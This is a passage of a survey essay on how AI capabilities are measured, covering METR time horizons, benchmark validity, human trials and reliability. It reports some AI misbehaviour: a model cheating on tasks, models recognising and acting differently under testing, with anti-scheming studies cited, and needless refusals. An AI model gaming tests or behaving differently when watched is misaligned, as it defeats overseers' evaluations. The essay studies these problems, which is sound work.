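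Error bars don't show which trend to use. The trend since 2024 is more relevant if developers' methods changed around then, but it is based on fewer models than the longer trend, which includes some systems that have little in common with today's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart have already overshot, citing OpenAI's figures for real research tasks inside the company, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026.

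### When the tasks run out

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave three answers in June. The model had cheated on some tasks, and METR (2026) calculated its horizon under three ways of scoring those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
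| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between the first and last results equals more than 13 months of progress, even at METR's fastest trend. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

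The underlying problem is that the suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, which a more honest model would not have changed. METR called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report (METR, 2026) and has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five difficult tasks and other evidence to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research.

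METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A single doubling time would not show this difference between kinds of task.

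*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks that major developers use in their technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the leading models. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Under the logistic model, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. A tester would therefore need about 25 of the easier questions to learn as much about the AI model's ability as from one question that it gets right half the time.

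*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) bases a theory on this effect. In the theory, a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems, and it loses value as developers or their models become familiar with it. As systems improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish between them, and few experts can write more of these. The theory assumes that harder questions cost ever more to produce, so it cannot show how quickly costs will rise. Akhtar and colleagues' results partly support the theory. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowds of paid workers, but keeping the test data private did not visibly make benchmarks last longer. One possible reason is that models improve at the skill being tested, which makes hidden questions easier too.

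### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the main alternative to METR's chart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) introduced the method, which works like NIST's model of ability and difficulty but uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 73%. On the logistic scale, B is about one unit ahead. On a newer, harder benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, so C is about one unit ahead of B. If both benchmarks separate models equally sharply, C is about two units ahead of A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common.

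The result depends on B. If B was trained specifically for the old benchmark and would otherwise have scored 62%, its real lead over A is only half a unit, and C's is 1.5. Testing all three models on a later benchmark might reveal this. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so new results can change an old model's value without anyone running that model again. Anyone measuring progress should therefore take the old and new models' values from the same edition of the index.

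Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch AI's index can draw on many more benchmarks than METR's method, but that its unit is harder to interpret. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a point has no meaning outside the index. Anyone who claims that progress has become twice as fast is assuming that a point near 150 represents as much progress as a point near 130.

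In a report published on 5 November, METR relied on Anthropic's version of this index to assess the company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of the reasons for the wider range. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Progress could also be faster than the estimate if automation speeds up more of the research.

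The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models are evidence against this, but outsiders cannot test them.

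### Progress in efficiency

Researchers also try to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more computing power. They usually estimate how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance is falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a fall of 45% to 81% per year.

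A deeper problem is that the gain in efficiency depends on the size of the model, as Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate put the total gain over those years at 22,000-fold. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time, added figures from other studies, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They then compared models of different sizes and found that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more computing power as models get larger. Allowing for this, they could account for a gain of 6,930-fold, most of it at large sizes. Any stated rate of progress in efficiency therefore needs to specify the size of model it applies to.

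### Gains that vanished under equal conditions

Published improvements have sometimes failed to add up to any progress. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong et al., 2009) examined research on search engines from 1998 to 2008. Many papers reported that a new method beat a baseline on standard test collections. Ten improvements of 5%, each building on the last, would have raised scores by 63%, but the study found no upward trend. Researchers had kept comparing their methods with weak baselines, which often scored below the median system in the contests for which the collections were made.

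*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) found something similar in work on teaching networks to judge how alike two images are. Papers at the time claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Some had given the new method a stronger network than the old method had, and many had used test results to guide training. When the paper compared the methods with the same network and equally careful tuning, the improvements were marginal at best.

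Language-model research has repeated some of these mistakes. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) re-tested methods meant to improve models' mathematics. One popular test had only 30 problems, so a single answer moved the score by 3.3 percentage points, and changing the random seed could move it by more than many of the reported gains. Under equal conditions, most of the gains from reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers) were much smaller than claimed, and many were not statistically significant. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better. The study mostly covered small open models, so it doesn't show that the much larger improvements in leading models were not real.

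METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

Weak baselines are less of a problem for METR's time horizons, because METR runs all the models on largely the same tasks and has no new method of its own to promote. The cases above give more reason to doubt a developer's claim that its latest training method caused a gain than to doubt that models have improved since 2019.

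### Reporting more than one number

A claim of progress should come with an uncertainty interval for the trend as well as for each model, and with the results of every reasonable analysis. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Combining the horizons in the table for Opus 4.6 with METR's three trends gives one-year forecasts from 19 to 209 hours. All of these forecasts exceed two working days (16 hours), whichever horizon and trend are used. They exceed a working month of 160 hours only when the fastest trend is combined with a starting horizon close to the headline figure.

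Analysts can also compare methods by how well they predict results left out of the fit. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and found that a curve with the same slope for every model best predicted the missing results. Nguyen and Fithian used that version as their baseline and improved on it. These checks guard against overfitting, but they can't show whether the trend will continue, because the held-out tasks come from the same suite.

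Nguyen and Fithian could rework the time horizons because METR had published the results. The November report on Anthropic is much harder to check. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers, and METR acknowledges that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

### Forecasts that have come due

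Registering a forecast in advance stops people from choosing the trend after seeing the result. It also tests the field's maturity, since one of Apollo Research's six questions was how accurately results on current systems predict how future systems will behave.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) about AI's future performance. It compared their answers with events in 2025. These are the average probabilities they had given to what happened:

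| Outcome by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress every time. On the Olympiad question, the experts' average probability has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four outcomes are related, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. Even so, AI researchers seem to predict a model's loss from its computing power much better than they predict what models will be able to do.

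*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a more recent forecast on METR's scale. Early in 2026, a METR staff member predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked too low.

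This forecast may never get an unambiguous score. Its median of 24 hours is above the 16-hour limit of the task suite it was based on, and a result on METR's new tasks would measure something slightly different. The last change of tasks moved one model's time horizon by 57%. Forecasters need to specify in advance which tasks and rules will be used to score a forecast like this, and the suite has to include tasks that the best models still fail when the forecast comes due.

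## Whether scores measure the named ability and predict results in use

Researchers have studied construct validity mainly by examining benchmarks and comparing them with one another. They have tested whether scores predict results in use by running trials in which people do real or realistic work.

### How benchmark makers define what they test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model reduced them to 522, and experts read those to decide which to keep. The team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it claimed to measure, how its makers chose and scored the tasks, and what evidence they gave for their conclusions.

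| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The first row includes definitions that reviewers judged to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". These made up 47.8% of the definitions, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Many benchmark makers also used whatever data was easy to get, which can distort a test in ways they don't notice. For example, students sit the American contest exam AIME without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

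A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers. Agreement between the two reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The figure for statistical tests is probably more dependable than the one for contested definitions, because checking whether a paper has error bars takes less judgement. The review left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, which include many of the tests used in release decisions.

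Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the construct, including what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that construct, so that a model does not fail a reasoning test because it struggled with the answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range the construct covers.
4. Explain the limits of any data reused from older tests.
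5. Check for contamination and keep some questions unpublished.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for the reason the test assumes.
8. Argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what it claims to.

They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its makers described as useful for probing "informal reasoning". They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although models did much worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. They are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning, because a model also needs to understand the wording and do the arithmetic.

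### Benchmarks that claim to be general

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They argued that benchmarks of "general" vision or language understanding are limited sets of tasks assembled by particular people, and that others then treated success on them as progress towards a universal ability. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in the children's book behind their title. The museum claims to contain everything, but Grover, a Sesame Street character, finds odd, limited collections and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

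On this view, researchers can build a faithful benchmark only for a well-specified task, such as translating a given set of hospital letters from Polish into English, and not for something as broad as understanding language. This is a strong objection to the names of benchmarks but a weaker one to the idea that abilities can be general, because researchers can test whether a model that does well on one test also does well on many others.

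*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists this objection among many others. The researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, which cover technical faults such as poor documentation as well as commercial pressure to report record scores. Because they looked for papers whose main subject was criticism, their review shows how many kinds of fault exist but not how common each one is.

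Their concern is practical because benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models are classed as posing systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. One problem they discuss is "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one. Developers can do this because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability.

### Comparing tests that share a name

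If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a test of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, then compared the rankings on the other 48.

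Scores on reasoning tests correlated with one another, but they correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge tests. This may be because both kinds of test depend on a single general ability, whose effect Desai and colleagues did not try to remove. Either way, someone choosing between these models would learn little from a "reasoning" score that they could not learn from a "knowledge" score.

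The safety tests had the opposite problem. Rankings on benchmarks of bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection often had little relation to rankings on other benchmarks with the same label, and sometimes tended in the opposite direction. The tests may still be sound, because "bias" may cover several separate problems, just as the Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. In that case, a developer that reports one bias benchmark has reported on only one of those problems, and might have done worse on another.

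BBQ, the bias benchmark that developers report most often, may not measure bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it associates strength with men, or because it reasons badly and guesses. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

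Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two benchmarks shared a format, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, predicted their agreement about twice as strongly as whether they were meant to measure the same thing. A company checking whether two results support each other should therefore prefer tests with different formats.

### Why refusing is not the same as being safe

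Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic criticised this practice in advice on safety evaluations that it published on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The main example in the advice is conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused all of them would score very well but fail people who needed support or directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company counts a bare refusal to someone in crisis as a failure.

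In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to dislike needless refusals, but evidence from other researchers supports the recommendation. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tended to do worse on tests of answering harmless questions, so a refusal score partly measures general caution.

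Refusals also distort tests of accuracy. When OpenAI tested Claude models from 2025 for hallucination (confident false statements), the models refused up to 70% of the questions and were still often wrong when they did answer. Suppose one model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while a second refuses 10 and gets 30 of the other 90 wrong. The first makes half as many false statements, but a larger share of its answers are wrong (half, compared with a third). Which model is safer depends on whether users can get help elsewhere when a model refuses.

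Tests that stop after one reply also miss failures that emerge later in a conversation. People often extract harmful information gradually, and Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth.

### What a claim assumes

Steph Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks people should read safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what was measured and which claims that supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026). Someone who cannot name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. Picking it from the list is evidence about their knowledge of geography, but only answering without the list would show that they can recall the name.

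Batalis applies the same distinction to biology tests. In some, a model has to find errors that testers planted in published laboratory instructions. A good score is not direct evidence that the model could help a user work out why an experiment failed, because the user may not know which details matter and the cause may not be in the instructions.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, breaks such inferences into steps. It argues that a score supports a conclusion only when combined with assumptions, and that more ambitious conclusions require more assumptions.

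| Conclusion from the score | What it assumes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new questions of the same kind | The questions are a large enough random sample, and the model is independent of them | Years of reusing ImageNet put this in doubt |
| It will do as well on other tests of the task | Performance survives changes in the data and scoring | On new image sets, rankings held but scores fell |
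| It is good at the task in general | The questions and scoring represent the task | 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are breeds of dog |
| It will be useful in a particular application | The scoring reflects what each mistake would cost | Weather benchmarks often penalise missed storms too little |
| No model could do better | The models were varied and had all the relevant information | Poor predictions of young people's lives may reflect missing data |

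Deployment decisions depend on the fourth conclusion, and weather forecasting shows how it can fail. GraphCast was the first machine-learning model to beat a leading conventional forecasting system on several measures in a benchmark called WeatherBench, but its longer-range forecasts were often too smooth. Suppose there is a 10% chance of wind at 30 metres per second and a 90% chance of wind at 10. If the benchmark scores forecasts by squared error, the single forecast with the best average score is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 metres per second. A wind-farm operator who relies on that forecast will not prepare for a possible storm.

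According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the results in developers' safety reports often look strong, but the developers usually do not explain why those results indicate safety.

### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, leading models could solve more than 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) describes a randomised trial that METR ran that year to find out whether such models made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

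The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so a survey would have given the wrong answer.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, used newer tools and got a different result. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought the real benefit was larger, because many developers did not submit tasks they had become unwilling to do without AI, which probably removed tasks where it would have helped most. The slowdown of early 2025 is no longer a good guide to current tools, but it shows that a benchmark score and expert expectations could both be far from the result in use.

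Software needs to do more than pass a test. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for their strictness. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the automated tests. Some broke other code or did not meet the project's quality standards.

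In this study, a pass on the benchmark was a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code in response to the maintainer's comments, so they may still have been able to write acceptable code.

### Trials with novices and patients

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on weapons risk. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. By then, leading models were already outscoring the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test.

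About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

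The trial is a good reason not to treat a high virology score as proof that a model turns novices into capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because the interval includes more than a doubling. The models tested are also now more than a year old, so the trial cannot establish whether Claude Mythos 5.1 or its successors would help.

Bean also led a larger trial of chatbots that give medical advice, published with other colleagues in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. In it, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom received medical scenarios written by doctors. Some could consult one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

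| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Chatbot users often left out details that the model needed, or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Neither the models' results on medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, which is a reason for caution about using simulated people as a cheap replacement for a trial.

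GPT-4o did help in a different arrangement. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, studied a tool that uses it to check clinicians' decisions in the background and warn them about possible errors. Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the contrast is plausible because the clinicians could supply the relevant facts and recognise a useful warning. A score for GPT-4o alone could not have distinguished between the two arrangements.

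### What an average leaves out

An average score also doesn't show how dependable a system is. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a set of tasks. One succeeds on the same 70% every time, while the other has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A company can learn which tasks to give the first agent. If it gives the second agent a task once a day, the agent will get through a five-day week without a failure only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

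*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) proposes 12 measures of reliability in four groups: whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its confidence matches its success, and how bad its failures are. The researchers tested 14 models on two benchmarks of tasks that require tools. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. Two benchmarks cannot represent every use of agents, but the finding helps explain why a company might not trust a model to work unsupervised even when its scores rise.

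Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point. Scores on individual questions typically moved by almost seven points, but gains on some cancelled losses on others. The stable average would not help a user whose question was one of those with a lower score.

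### Behaviour that testers missed

Some failures are too rare or unusual for a test to catch. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, it spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the model's system card, describes about 12 lines of investigation, which found no sign of coherent harmful goals. The investigations missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model in internal use.

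The difference in the number of sessions could alone produce such a result. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 10,000. Testers who run 500 sessions have a 5% chance of seeing it, while staff who run 50,000 have a chance of more than 99%. Staff also give a model longer and stranger tasks than testers think of. Monitored use inside a company therefore provides valuable evidence, though it exposes the company, and sometimes outsiders, to the behaviour it is meant to find.

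Tests can overstate how common failures are when researchers search for them on purpose. Anthropic cautions against reading the rates from one such search as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment. Its researchers kept adjusting scenarios until they found interesting failures, often tailoring details to particular models, so another model might have a lower rate only because nobody had found the scenario that would make it fail. The relevance of a failure to deployment also depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

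### When scores have predicted results

Benchmark scores have predicted other results well in some fields. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study in which Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image-classification tasks. The models ranked in almost the same order as they had on ImageNet, so an engineer who picked the best ImageNet model as a starting point would usually have chosen well.

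The contest that AlphaFold won came even closer to real use. Its organisers ask competitors to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so they face much the same problem as a biologist with an unfamiliar protein. WeatherBench likewise tests models on recent weather, and its evaluation data changes each year, which makes it harder to score well by learning the test. In both fields the questions closely resemble the actual work, and the correct answers come from measurements of the real world. Few tests of language models have either advantage.

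### Why sound results may not join up

A company rarely has one study that connects a benchmark to the decision it has to make. It usually has to combine several studies, each of which makes part of the connection. Reynolds argues that the combined argument can fail even if every study is sound.

Two accurate findings may not show whether a law firm's reviewed memos will be reliable. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. If the tool fails to find an important case in 20% of its searches, one memo in five could still have a serious gap. Neither finding covers this failure, because the benchmark did not test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations that appeared in the drafts.

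Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. In a study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested two of the leading products and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for each.

Even when two studies cover the same drafts, the results may not combine. Suppose two systems each write 100 memos, and reviewers catch 90% of the defective drafts overall:

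| | Defective drafts | Caught by reviewers | Defective after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with the higher benchmark score | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| System with the lower benchmark score | 45 | 43 | 2 |
| Both | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The benchmark correctly predicted which system would write better drafts, and the 90% figure is also correct. Multiplying them suggests that the higher-scoring system will leave 0.5 defective memos and the other 4.5. In fact the higher-scoring system leaves more. Its few errors are omissions that reviewers rarely notice, while the other system's are mostly invented citations that reviewers easily catch. The correct calculation for each system is

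P(final defect) = P(defective draft) × P(reviewers miss it, given a defective draft from that system)

The mistake was using the average for both systems in the last term. Nobody could detect this from the two headline figures. The firm would need to know how well reviewers did on each system's drafts.

Some of the answers in an evaluation can also come from a different model without anyone noticing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluations of Claude Fable 5 that used Anthropic's own coding software. When a filter flagged a prompt, the software had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead and recorded the switch only in a separate log. A score from such a test measures the combined service, which is what a customer of that software would use, but not what Fable 5 can do alone.

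Reynolds proposes that the law firm test the whole process on its own work. In his invented example, an employment-law group in Ontario wants a tool to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind that nobody used while developing the tool. Lawyers list the authorities each memo should cite before they see the tool's draft. Other lawyers then review the drafts, and separate scorers count the defects before and after review.

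The firm decides in advance to accept defects in at most 3% of final memos and to allow no citations that can't be traced to a source. It also runs a harder test in which irrelevant cases appear near the top of the search results.

| Request and condition | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
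| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Rejected |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Rejected |

The firm could reasonably use the tool for termination clauses, with full review, but not for notice periods. If it had pooled the two kinds of request under normal search, it would have found 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75%, and might have rejected a use that worked. No broken citations remained after review in the 200 termination-clause memos, but by the same kind of bound the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

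The trial does not show whether the model's benchmark score predicted these results. The firm tested only one system, so it cannot tell whether a higher-scoring one would have produced fewer defects. It doesn't need to know that for this decision, because the trial replaces the benchmark as evidence. The benchmark may still have helped the firm choose which tool to try.

A firm can run a trial like this if it can define its requests and check the answers before they reach a client. The trial covers one version of the tool, so a new model or an updated database would require another test. Developers of general-purpose models have a harder task, because they cannot list in advance the requests that millions of users will make, and they cannot measure the most dangerous outcomes by letting them occur.

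## Whether models behave the same when tested

A model may recognise a test from its wording and behave differently, or its developer may have trained it on similar tests, so that it does better on the test than elsewhere. AI testers have no way to calculate these effects and correct for them. A physicist can do this when a cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures, because the disturbance follows the same law every time.

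### Watched people and tuned cars

Psychologists have a similar problem with people. Hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an observer. Researchers can hide the observer or wait until people get used to being watched. Waiting doesn't work with a language model, which normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. But testers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with people. Psychologists also know roughly why people want to look good in front of others, but a model that behaves well in a test may do so for different reasons.

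Carmakers offer a closer parallel to training a model towards a test. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real fuel consumption in new European cars grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015, partly because makers tuned cars to the official test. Volkswagen went further and installed software that detected the American emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

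Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so investigators would have no such code to find.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation is a test, by reading its written reasoning for signs that it suspects one, or by examining its internal activity.

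*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method. It showed 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. Its score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. But the choice of transcripts affects the result. All the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than others, and this alone could change which model seemed best at recognizing tests.

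OpenAI found a much sharper contrast when it asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. A model that behaved well only when it classified a conversation as a test would pass nearly all of these tests but could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations.

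Asking a model whether it is being tested may draw its attention to clues it would otherwise have ignored, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on its awareness, provided it answers honestly. Written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show that one model was more aware than the other.

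Outside testers may also miss awareness because many developers show them only a summary of the reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

A model's internal activity can reveal awareness of being tested that its text doesn't mention, though the two signals often disagree. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal patterns that separated tests from real conversations in all six open models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal patterns were little help in predicting which responses would show it.

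Developers' system cards from 2026 describe a growing problem, mostly without a single comparable rate:

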